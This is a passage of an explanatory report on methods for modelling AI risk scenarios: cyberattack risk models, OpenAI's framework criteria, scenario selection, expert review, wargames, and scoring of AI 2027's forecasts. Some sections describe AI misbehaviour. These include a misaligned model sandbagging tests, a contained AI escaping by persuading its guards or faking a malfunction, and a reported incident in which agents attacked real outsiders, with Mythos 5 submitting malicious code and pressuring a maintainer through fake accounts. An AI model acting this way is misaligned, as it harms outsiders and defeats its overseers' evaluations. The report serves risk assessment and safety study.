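The SaferAI researchers ask their experts for conditional probabilities of this kind, so they don't treat the steps as independent. They also fix the AI's level of ability before asking, which removes much of the shared uncertainty, just as knowing whether the AI was strong would in the example. But they condition each step only on the one before it, which is enough if an attacker can't reach a step without completing all the earlier ones. The method also relies on experts keeping the condition in mind through dozens of estimates.

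Murray and colleagues' chain of steps also leaves out the link between the number of actors and the chance of success, although more criminals will probably attempt an attack that has become easier.

Assuming independence can also make a risk look too large. Suppose an attacker has two alternative routes and each works half the time. If the routes are independent, at least one works with probability 0.75. If they work or fail together, the second adds nothing and the probability is 0.5. In a tree with both kinds of gate, an analyst who ignores dependence may not know whether the final number is too high or too low.

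### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram that shows these dependencies. Each circle stands for an uncertain quantity, with arrows coming from the quantities that directly affect it. Each circle also has a table giving the probabilities of its values for every combination of values of those quantities. For the gang with the unknown AI, one circle would stand for the AI's strength, with arrows to each of the four steps.

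The network can also take in new evidence. If investigators learn that the gang has completed the first step, the probability that it has the strong AI rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the estimates for the remaining steps rise too.

SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks, with benchmark scores feeding into the steps. SaferAI uses them to follow one attack from start to finish and calculate the damage. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, also use Bayesian networks, but to judge whether an AI model has pushed the risk in a whole area past a limit that should trigger a response, such as pausing its release. Their case study is phishing, where AI can write convincing messages, tailor them to each victim and send many more of them, but can also help to block them.

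The workshop paper, whose authors include people from both teams, compares the two approaches. The Berkeley team's networks can include defences as separate circles, so an analyst can see how better filters would change the result. SaferAI's first models hold defences fixed. However, a SaferAI model gives its result in dollars and shows at which stage of an attack protection would help most.

Larger networks are hard to fill in. A yes-or-no event that depends on three others needs 8 probabilities, one for each combination of their values, and an event that depends on ten others needs 1,024. An expert who struggles with 50 estimates can't supply thousands, and there is little data to use instead. Even checking which factors are related becomes a large task, since 5 factors form 10 pairs and 10 factors form 45.

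Standard networks also can't represent loops, such as when successful phishing leads companies to improve their filters and better filters lead criminals to change their messages. An analyst can represent this by repeating the network for each month, with the January filters affecting the February attacks, but then has to estimate every table again for each month or assume that the tables stay the same.

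### Why loss of control fits poorly

Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover the main risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which include loss of control. They argue that these risks all involve an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense.

In the cyber models, uplift is the harm with AI divided by the harm without it. This ratio can't be calculated for an AI system escaping from its developers, because the baseline without AI is zero. This is a serious gap, since an analyst has to estimate the number of attempts and their chance of success directly instead of adjusting past figures. The cyber researchers describe the same difficulty with entirely new kinds of attack, and they treat it as a different problem from the one their method solves.

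The number of actors is also hard to define. AI 2027's leading company runs 200,000 copies of one model, which could count as one actor or as 200,000. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to escape this year. If the copies behave independently, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one tries. If they all behave alike, there is a 0.1 percent chance that all 1,000 try at once. The expected number of attempts is one in both cases, so SaferAI's formula would give the same result for a likely incident with one rogue copy and an unlikely one with a thousand.

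Test scores are also less trustworthy here than when the threat is a criminal using AI, because a misaligned model might do badly on purpose, as Agent-4 may have done in AI 2027. Murray and colleagues point out that if tests miss some of a model's abilities, for this or any other reason, every risk model that relies on those tests will underestimate the risk.

Researchers have no agreed list of steps to start from. Cybersecurity has the MITRE catalogue, which is based on years of observed attacks, but Jackson and colleagues find no equivalent for loss of control and no historical cases from which to compile one. The steps may also change in response to the safeguards. In Barrett and Baum's tree, a superintelligence might escape by persuading its guards to release it, or by pretending to malfunction so that they switch off the containment. A more capable AI would be better at all of this,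 so the conditions in the tree are far from independent. They also note that building a seed AI earlier might make it easier to contain but leave less time to make its goals safe.

Gradual disempowerment fits this approach worst, because it has no first event and no moment of success or failure. Murray and colleagues do not claim their method works for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour market disruption.

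Some researchers use rougher numbers instead. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts likelihood and severity into broad bands. An analyst who can't choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for a step can still give that range. But the uncertainty grows quickly when analysts multiply the likelihoods of several steps. If three steps are each uncertain by a factor of 10, the highest possible result is 1,000 times the lowest.

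## How many scenarios are enough, and should they carry probabilities?

SaferAI modelled nine cyberattacks out of 560 combinations, and the Centre for Future Generations wrote ten endings out of 512. Neither team had calculated that nine or ten would be enough. Researchers who can't cover every scenario need reasons for keeping some and dropping others, and those reasons often conflict.

### Criteria that conflict

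Authors mostly judge a scenario by whether it is plausible, internally consistent and relevant to a decision, how severe the harm is, and how much it differs from the others in the set.

Consistency is the least controversial criterion because a self-contradictory future can't happen, but it may not eliminate many scenarios. Only one of the Centre's four published rules removes a contradiction, and that rule alone would have left 448 of the 512 combinations. The other three depend on what the team considered plausible or relevant.

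Suppose an author writing about hospitals has three candidate scenarios and room for two. In one, a gang shuts a single hospital for a week. In another, AI agents disable every hospital in the country on the same night. In the third, hospitals slowly lose the ability to plan their staffing without AI. The gang is the most plausible, the nationwide attack is the most severe, and the staffing problem differs most from the others because it has no attacker. A health minister deciding whether to pay for better backups would drop the staffing problem as irrelevant, even if it were the most likely.

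### OpenAI's selection rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on AI models' abilities that could cause severe harm, contains an explicit selection rule. OpenAI tracks an area of ability only if the risk meets all five criteria. The company applies these criteria to whole areas such as cybersecurity, but the gang's attack on one hospital illustrates each one.

| Criterion | Requirement | Attack on one hospital |
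|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from advanced AI to severe harm | The path is clear, but the harm is too small |
| Measurable | Tests of the model can closely track the potential for harm | Partly, through tests of finding software flaws |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Fails |
| Net new | Impossible at that scale, by that actor or at that cost with the tools of about 2021 | Passes if the gang was previously too unskilled |
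| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right | Passes |

OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity because an area needs only one plausible, sufficiently severe threat to qualify. It also tracks biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement.

Even an extremely severe risk can be left off OpenAI's list of tracked risks. In 2025, the company moved nuclear weapons from that list to a list of research topics, explaining that their development can't be fully studied outside a classified setting and pointing to physical barriers such as obtaining fissile material. An AI model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, which is central to many loss-of-control scenarios, is also on the research list because OpenAI considers the threat model immature. Gradual disempowerment would probably be left off the tracked list too. It could meet the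 last criterion, because a permanent loss of power is hard to put right, but no test of a model measures how much a government still needs its citizens.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the 2025 version, judging that it didn't meet the criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. The blogger thezvi replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a wider response doesn't excuse the company from tracking the risk. The earlier version had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could plausibly cause severe harm, so the exclusion is easier to defend for 2025 models than for later ones. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the revision, with some praising its clearer risk categories.

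In May 2026, OpenAI published a different list of risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. This list covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. The framework also sets a much lower threshold for severity, at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore selects different risks from the same models depending on whether it is setting its own priorities or meeting legal duties.

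The five criteria come from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025). According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the most dangerous levels the framework describes.

### Why a total is a lower bound

A selection rule can't show that the selected scenarios are enough. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no objective criteria for a sufficient set. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established lists of attacks, and it is harder still for loss of control. Adding up the harm from the selected scenarios is therefore likely to give only a lower bound on the total harm.

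The expected harm from the scenarios analysts have modelled is only a lower bound on the total, so it can show that a system fails a safety limit but not that it passes. Suppose a regulator will accept up to $100 million a year in expected harm from AI-enabled attacks on hospitals. Analysts model three kinds of attack and estimate the harm at $30 million, $20 million and $10 million. The $60 million total is below the limit, but attacks that nobody modelled could add another $50 million, so the regulator can't certify that the risk is acceptable. If the three attacks had added up to $120 million, the regulator would already know that the risk was too high.

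It is more useful for comparing safeguards. If better backups would prevent $25 million of the modelled harm and staff training would prevent $15 million, backups look like the better choice whether the true total is $60 million or $110 million. This assumes that the missing attacks respond to both safeguards in roughly the same way. Suppose the analysts overlooked an attack that tampers with drug pumps and does $40 million of harm a year. Backups wouldn't help, but training might stop half of these attacks. Training would then prevent $35 million of harm in total, while backups would still prevent only $25 million.

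The total also stops being a lower bound if the individual estimates are too high, or if the scenarios overlap and the analyst counts some harm twice. The reasoning doesn't work for uplift, the change in harm caused by AI, because that change can be negative. AI appeared to reduce the harm in two of SaferAI's nine models, so adding the missing attacks could move the total change in either direction.

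Assessors can improve coverage by starting from the AI system instead of a list of familiar attacks. In the method by Wisakanto and colleagues, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can do in its setting, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from these features to possible harms and backward from harms to the features that make them possible. They also consider what could happen if the system is bad at something, which a list of attacks would miss. But they could still overlook a harm that doesn't fit the method's categories.

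Adding scenarios also leaves less time to study each one. SaferAI asked each of nine experts for 50 sets of estimates to cover a single attack. Participants in the workshop doubted that very detailed models were worthwhile when data are poor, because the results can depend too heavily on weakly supported assumptions. Researchers may learn more from ten rough scenarios than from a single detailed one that takes the same number of expert hours.

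### Measuring how different scenarios are

An author with room for only a few scenarios can at least avoid near-duplicates. Henrik Carlsen of the Stockholm Environment Institute has worked on ways to measure how much scenarios differ. *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development* (Carlsen, 2024) gives the distance between each pair of the five societies in the climate framework, with larger numbers for bigger differences.

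| | SSP2 | SSP3 | SSP4 | SSP5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 (sustainability) | 3.7 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| SSP2 (middle of the road) | | 3.9 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| SSP3 (regional rivalry) | | | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SSP4 (inequality) | | | | 4.8 |

Dropping SSP2 would raise the average distance between scenarios from about 4.2 to 4.6, and the distance between the closest pair from 2.2 to 3.7. Someone choosing scenarios only for diversity would therefore drop SSP2, even though about 30 percent of studies used it. Researchers presumably want a central case for comparison, which makes SSP2 relevant despite adding little diversity.

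The distances also depend on which features someone compares and how much weight each one gets. SSP1 and SSP5 are slightly closer together than the average pair. Their projected populations in 2100 are similar, and adapting to a changed climate is easy in both. But they are opposites in how hard it is to cut emissions, so a negotiator who cared mainly about emissions might put them at opposite ends of the set.

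In 2016, Carlsen and colleagues used the method to check an older set of IPCC emissions storylines and found them less diverse than they could have been. *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024) found that six global sets did relatively well, but that there was a trade-off between covering the range of futures and avoiding redundancy. As a set grows, new scenarios tend to be more similar to existing ones.

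A diverse set of scenarios can still be of little use for a particular decision. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) therefore also looks for futures that expose a policy's weaknesses. For example, a hospital plan that relies on fast software repairs might fail in hundreds of simulated futures, and planners would learn more from a few very different failures than from ten similar ones.

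### The case for leaving probabilities out

The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and think about the decisions that could lead to it, rather than focus on which was most probable.

There are also technical reasons for leaving the numbers out. *Hot War* is so detailed that the chance of it happening exactly as written is close to zero. A forecaster could estimate the chance of something broader, such as any war between the United States and China over AI. But the Centre's ten endings don't cover every possibility, so their probabilities shouldn't add up to 100 percent, and nobody knows how much to reserve for everything else. In the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, "other scenarios" had the highest median of any answer.

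The probabilities also depend on what readers do, since the governments the Centre hopes to advise can make *Diplomacy* more likely by negotiating. Forecasters could allow for this by giving one probability of war if there is a treaty and another if there isn't, which would help governments more than a single number.

But a set of scenarios without probabilities still contains judgements of likelihood. The Centre made such judgements when it discarded combinations as implausible. It also projected how AI systems in each scenario would score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills from the evaluation group METR. A score of 1 matches a strong reference solution, and the Centre took 0.75 as the best AI result for 2024. For the end of 2025, it projected 1.21 in *Take-off*, its fastest scenario, and noted that the median forecast on Metaculus was the same. A careful reader could see from this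 that forecasters expected 2025 to look more like the Centre's fast scenarios than its slow ones. Other readers may assume that all five scenarios are equally likely, which is probably a bad forecast.

### What rankings and limits require

Jackson and colleagues object that planners can't easily set priorities, weigh trade-offs or choose defensible limits on risk using scenarios that lack probabilities. Suppose the nationwide hospital attack would do 1,000 times as much harm as the attack on one hospital. Its expected harm is ten times as large if it is a hundredth as likely, but only a tenth as large if it is a ten-thousandth as likely. Adding detail to the two scenarios wouldn't show which likelihood is right.

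A company can set some limits without publishing probabilities. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards before a model gains certain capabilities. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI named Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some Astra research in August until it could meet a tougher security standard.

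So a threat model changed what a company did, even without a published probability. But a capability limit doesn't show how much risk remains below it, or whether the same effort would prevent more harm elsewhere. OpenAI reports that, for its legal framework, it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but its published risk levels describe only what a model can do.

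Planners can often manage with ranges, as these invented figures show.

| Threat | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a region's hospitals | 1–10% | 1,000 | 10–100 |
| Sabotage of a power grid | 0.1–10% | 5,000 | 5–500 |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.01–0.1% | 10 million | 1,000–10,000 |

The pandemic is the largest risk even at its lowest estimate, so planners can make it the priority without a more precise figure. They can't rank the other two because their ranges overlap. If a regulator allowed 200 expected deaths a year from any one threat, the pandemic would exceed the limit and the hospital attack would not, but the grid would need more study. Ranking the threats by likelihood and severity would be less helpful. It would show that the pandemic is the least likely of the three and the deadliest, but not whether its expected harm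 is the largest.

Workshop participants also wanted analysts to combine several weak sources of evidence to reach at least order-of-magnitude estimates. Jackson and colleagues add that the evidence needed depends on the decision. Someone enforcing a limit may need cautious, upper-bound estimates, while someone choosing between safeguards may only need to know which prevents more harm. The Centre's choice would not work for dividing a budget between threats, but it is reasonable for a set that helps officials imagine unfamiliar futures, provided the Centre warns them not to treat those futures as equally likely.

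### Several models instead of one

Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at the workshop that the field will need more than one risk model of the same threat, partly because different questions require different models. A regulator checking whether a risk has crossed a limit needs a model that gives clear results near the limit, while a hospital choosing safeguards needs one that describes the steps of an attack accurately.

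Several models can also support the same decision even when their estimates of the risk differ. Suppose that in one model, attacks on hospitals cause $40 million of harm a year, of which backups would prevent $20 million and training $10 million. In another, with many more attackers, the harm is $400 million a year, of which backups would prevent $150 million and training $100 million. The totals differ by a factor of ten, but in both models backups prevent more harm than training. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such agreement may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of the totals.

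Averaging the two models would give $220 million, a figure that neither model supports, and would hide the disagreement about the number of attackers. Weather forecasters average models successfully by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Jackson and colleagues see this as a possible approach for AI, but no AI risk model has a record of predicting catastrophes that could be used to calculate the weights.

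Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they share sources. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* describes how a few dominant models can bias studies that pool many climate scenarios. AI risk modelling is a much younger field, and two teams could easily consult the same experts, rely on the same benchmarks and ask the same AI model to simulate the experts they couldn't recruit. If they then agreed that backups should come first, they might only be repeating the same mistake.

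## Testing scenarios

Two risk models can agree because they share a mistake, so researchers also need tests that a scenario could fail. They can ask outside experts to look for errors, have people act out the events, run an experiment on one step in the scenario, or later compare its predictions for specific dates with what happened.

### Expert review

In the simplest kind of review, authors send out a draft and ask for comments, as the AI 2027 team did with more than 100 people. This catches many mistakes with little effort. But reviewers see the authors' answer before forming their own, and someone shown an estimate of 80 percent is more likely to suggest 70 than 30.

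Structured reviews are meant to prevent this. In the Delphi procedure that Murray and colleagues used for their cyber models, experts write down their own estimates and reasons before any discussion. The organisers then steer the discussion towards the factors on which the experts differ most, and experienced forecasters question the experts' reasons. The experts don't have to agree. Suppose one expert gives the gang in the hospital example a 20 percent chance of reaching the records undetected and another gives it 70 percent. The discussion may reveal that the first expert pictured a hospital with security staff on duty all night and the second pictured one without. The scenario's authors can then specify which kind of hospital they mean.

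Reviewers might also accept numbers that only look reasonable, so the SaferAI team planted three false estimates, each with a false rationale, among twelve.

| Step of the attack | Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

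The reviewer leaned towards the original figure all three times. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a reviewer who catches such errors only half the time would still catch all three one time in eight. The team had also warned him that the scenario might contain false values, so he probably read it more suspiciously than usual. Murray and colleagues print his comments on the three false estimates but not on the nine genuine ones, so readers can't tell whether he objected to those too. Someone who objected to six of the twelve at random would include all three false ones about one time in eleven.

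The planted errors were large, between 20 and 65 percentage points, but two of the responses were mild. A team that took "a little high" literally might have lowered 90 percent to 85 and kept most of the error.

Some errors surface only after publication. The AI Futures Project shared a graph of its forecast for AI coding ability that contained a mistake, and a critic writing as titotal published a long critique of the forecasting model behind AI 2027's dates. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland argues that people can't avoid decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. Someone who goes to law school, for example, is counting on a long career afterwards. That is a good reason to make some forecast, but it doesn't show that a particular model is better than an informed guess.

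### Sensitivity analysis

Reviewers have limited time, so it helps to know which estimates deserve most of it. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one assumption at a time and records how much the result moves. The invented hospital model predicted 600 cancelled operations a year. Suppose experts think each factor could plausibly lie within these ranges:

| Factor | Central estimate | Plausible range | Cancelled operations a year |
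|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 40 | 20–80 | 300–1,200 |
| The agent finds a flaw | 0.5 | 0.4–0.6 | 480–720 |
| The gang reaches the records undetected | 0.2 | 0.05–0.4 | 150–1,200 |
| The backups fail | 0.5 | 0.4–0.6 | 480–720 |

Another month of work on the backups would barely change the answer, but better evidence on detection could change it a lot. Murray and colleagues suggest using the method this way to choose which experiments to run. They expect the most influential disagreements to be about quantities, such as the number of attempts, because quantities have no upper limit like the limit of 1 on probabilities.

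Changing one factor at a time can miss the worst cases. If attempts and undetected access were both at the top of their ranges, the hospital model would predict 2,400 cancelled operations, twice the highest total in the table.

The shape of a trend can affect a forecast more than any number in it. Suppose AI must double some ability 10 or 20 more times to automate AI research, and the next doubling takes five months. If every doubling takes five months, 10 doublings take 50 months and 20 take 100. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, 10 take about 33 months and 20 take about 44. Even an unlimited number of these shrinking doublings would take no more than 50 months (5 ÷ 0.1), so the number still needed makes little difference to the forecast.

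The AI Futures Project long based its forecast dates on the length of coding task that AI can complete, but forecasters disagree strongly about which kind of curve fits this measure. In August 2026 the group began giving most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because the choice of curve matters less for that measure. A sensitivity analysis can show that a forecast depends on the choice of curve, but not which curve is right.

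### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise on the hospital scenario, one player might run the hospital, another the gang, a third the police, and a fourth the company that rents out the AI agent. A facilitator announces that the patient records have become unreadable and tells each player only what someone in their role would know. The players negotiate and decide what to do. The facilitator works out the consequences using written rules, dice or judgement, moves the clock forward a day and starts the next turn. Afterwards the group discusses why people acted as they did.

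The exercise might reveal that nobody at the table has the authority to make the company switch off the agent. An author working alone could easily miss this and write that the company switched it off.

The best-documented AI game is Intelligence Rising, in which teams act for governments and technology companies as AI becomes more capable. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games run over four years. Races between the teams tended to destabilise the game world. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because teams had to protect their models to keep their lead. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

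RAND has run crisis exercises that cover hours or days instead of years. In one called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (2025), players acted as senior US national security officials after a major cyberattack, without knowing at first who or what was behind it. Their choices depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state or an AI system acting on its own. This matters for any loss-of-control scenario in which a government responds to a rogue AI, because the government would first have to work out that an AI was responsible.

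Much less is public about the roughly 25 games behind AI 2027 or the games that the AI Futures Project lists among the sources for Plan A. AI 2027 doesn't include the outcome statistics that Harms asked for.

Even a full tally would be hard to interpret. Suppose teams raced in 20 of 25 games, but the designers had started every game with two rivals only months apart and told players that the leader would dominate the world. Real governments might well race too, but the players may just have been responding to that setup. The facilitator also decides whether a secret project succeeds or a treaty holds, so 25 games under one facilitator are far from 25 independent trials. The account of Intelligence Rising relies on what facilitators noticed, and they may have been quicker to notice what they already expected.

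Designers can check whether a result depends on the game's setup by changing an assumption and playing again. If teams still race when one of them has a two-year lead, or when a different facilitator runs the game, the result is better evidence about the players. Who the players are also matters. A former minister knows what a cabinet would tolerate, but has nothing at stake in a game and may take more risks than in office.

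In a game, the AI's moves are the hardest to trust. The person playing a misaligned AI has to guess its goals, and that guess often comes from the same essays and stories that the designers read. A game can therefore show how officials might respond to a deceptive AI, but not whether an AI would deceive them.

### Experiments and incidents

Researchers can study AI behaviour directly, but usually for only one step of a scenario at a time. A positive result on one step can make a long scenario only moderately more likely, while a clear negative result can rule it out. Suppose a scenario has four steps, and each has a 50 percent chance of happening if the ones before it do. The whole scenario then has a probability of about 6 percent. Proving that the first step will happen raises this to about 13 percent, and proving that it is impossible reduces it to zero.

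In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found evidence of this kind by accident while testing AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge. It had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most severe case, which AISI (2026) described later, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm.

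Many loss-of-control scenarios include a step in which an AI harms outsiders because that helps it finish a task. The incident is good evidence that current models will sometimes do this, but much weaker evidence for the later steps. The agents were trying to solve a challenge that AISI had set them, whereas Agent-4 in AI 2027 pursues its own plan for months. The rate of 10 out of 122, about 8 percent, can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because all the runs used one challenge and unusually loose safeguards.

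In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulated copies to examine whether the model meant no harm because it thought it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the evaluation, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

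The incident and the replays make up for each other's weaknesses. The original test involved real people, but it happened once and nobody had designed it to answer this question. The researchers could vary and repeat the replays, but the people in those weren't real, and the model would have been right to conclude this. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that can conclude on poor grounds that it is in a simulation could do so anywhere.

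Experiments can also provide evidence against a step in a scenario. In AI 2027, AI systems speed up AI research well before they take it over, and the speedup begins with coding. In METR's randomised trial of AI coding tools from early 2025, experienced software developers took longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. A follow-up trial had trouble recruiting a representative sample because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and those developers were probably the ones AI helped most.

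The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025 and doesn't show how much later models have sped up AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines that speedup. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

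The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The cause is even harder to establish. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But the research group Epoch AI examined whether AI capabilities have accelerated and found that two separate trends best fit progress across several measures, with a jump and then faster improvement for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new type of model could speed up progress even if AI did none of the research. Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

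### Scoring dated claims

Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like", from August 2021, has had the longest time to be tested against events. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Scott Alexander, who wrote this, is also a co-author of AI 2027, but the successes the group lists are real. Kokotajlo's errors went in both directions. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero reached a strong human level in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to affect politics much more than it seems to have.

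AI 2027 contains more numbers, so it is easier to score. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with what actually happened.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
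| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The AI 2027 team converted its numerical predictions into a pace, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, the scenario was published in April 2025, when it valued the leading company at $300 billion, and it predicted a value of $500 billion two months later. The company took about six months to reach that value, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

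AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. It averaged the results within categories such as benchmarks and revenue, then across the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent, but AI Futures Project considers those figures less useful because seven of the 15 concern computing power. That is a reasonable choice, although each method implies a different end date for the scenario, which runs for 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65 percent of the pace, it would take about 51 months and finish in July 2029. At 84 percent, it would take 39 months and finish in mid-2028.

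AI's contribution to research, the measure most central to the scenario's plot, was among those that were lower than the scenario predicted. The authors had lowered their estimate of that contribution for early 2025, so they thought that by the end of the year it had only reached the level at which the scenario starts. The slowdown in METR's first trial fits the lower estimate.

Most of the claims without numbers held up, including the predictions of clumsy personal assistants and useful but unreliable coding agents. Some were easy to get right. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that a passage on how companies train their models was already true when they published it.

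*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, found that real events were only about a month behind the story. The story's predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. Five months of the story had taken six months of real time, a pace of about 83 percent. At that pace, the delay would grow to about seven months by the end of the story.

Risk models are harder to score because they seldom include dates for what they predict. Murray and colleagues hope to record predictions before other researchers run experiments on how much AI helps hackers. They also point to one of their models, which predicts a substantial increase in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve nearly all of the BountyBench tasks. Security firms should be able to see an increase that large. But AI and criminal methods are changing quickly, so it would be hard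 to show that this level of AI ability caused the increase.

### How the authors changed their dates

The AI 2027 authors have revised their forecasts several times, first towards later dates and then back towards 2027.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Individual authors | AGI | Medians from 2028 to 2035 |
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coding | Median 2029 |
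| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coding | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The history is easy to misread because the milestones differ. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) treats coding as automated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

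In January 2026, newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back the date of possible catastrophe. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". This exaggerates the change, because 2027 had been the authors' most likely year and their medians were already later. In the same article, Kokotajlo says that their timelines were longer than 2027 when AI 2027 was published and were now "a bit longer still". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several news reports, including one in the *Guardian*, contained substantial errors.

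The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had put the overall pace at about 75 percent of the scenario's.

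The revision also counted against Lifland and colleagues' own forecasting model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speedup of that size by November. They could conclude that the model's forecasts were too slow, or trust METR's estimate a little less because it conflicted with a model they had recently thought good enough to publish. They mostly concluded that the forecasts were too slow, but were still unsure why the model had failed.

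The new dates are sensitive to METR's estimate. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, one way to calculate AI's contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.3 if the true pace is 1.4 times the old one, and 2.3 if it is 2.9 times. A contribution of 1.3 would have fit the model's predictions much better.

Lifland and colleagues also tried several other methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their old model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Extrapolating the speedups that staff report in surveys gave mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on Anthropic's own data or on METR's reading of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

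Good forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives. But the authors' forecasts in February and November were quite different, so anyone planning around their dates needs a plan that will still work if the dates change again.

### The right pace by a different route

A scenario can correctly predict how capable AI becomes but be wrong about why. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the leading company trains Agent-0, its public model in late 2025, with 10^27 operations. It trains the successor, Agent-1, with 4 × 10^27, and the new data centres would allow training runs of 10^28.

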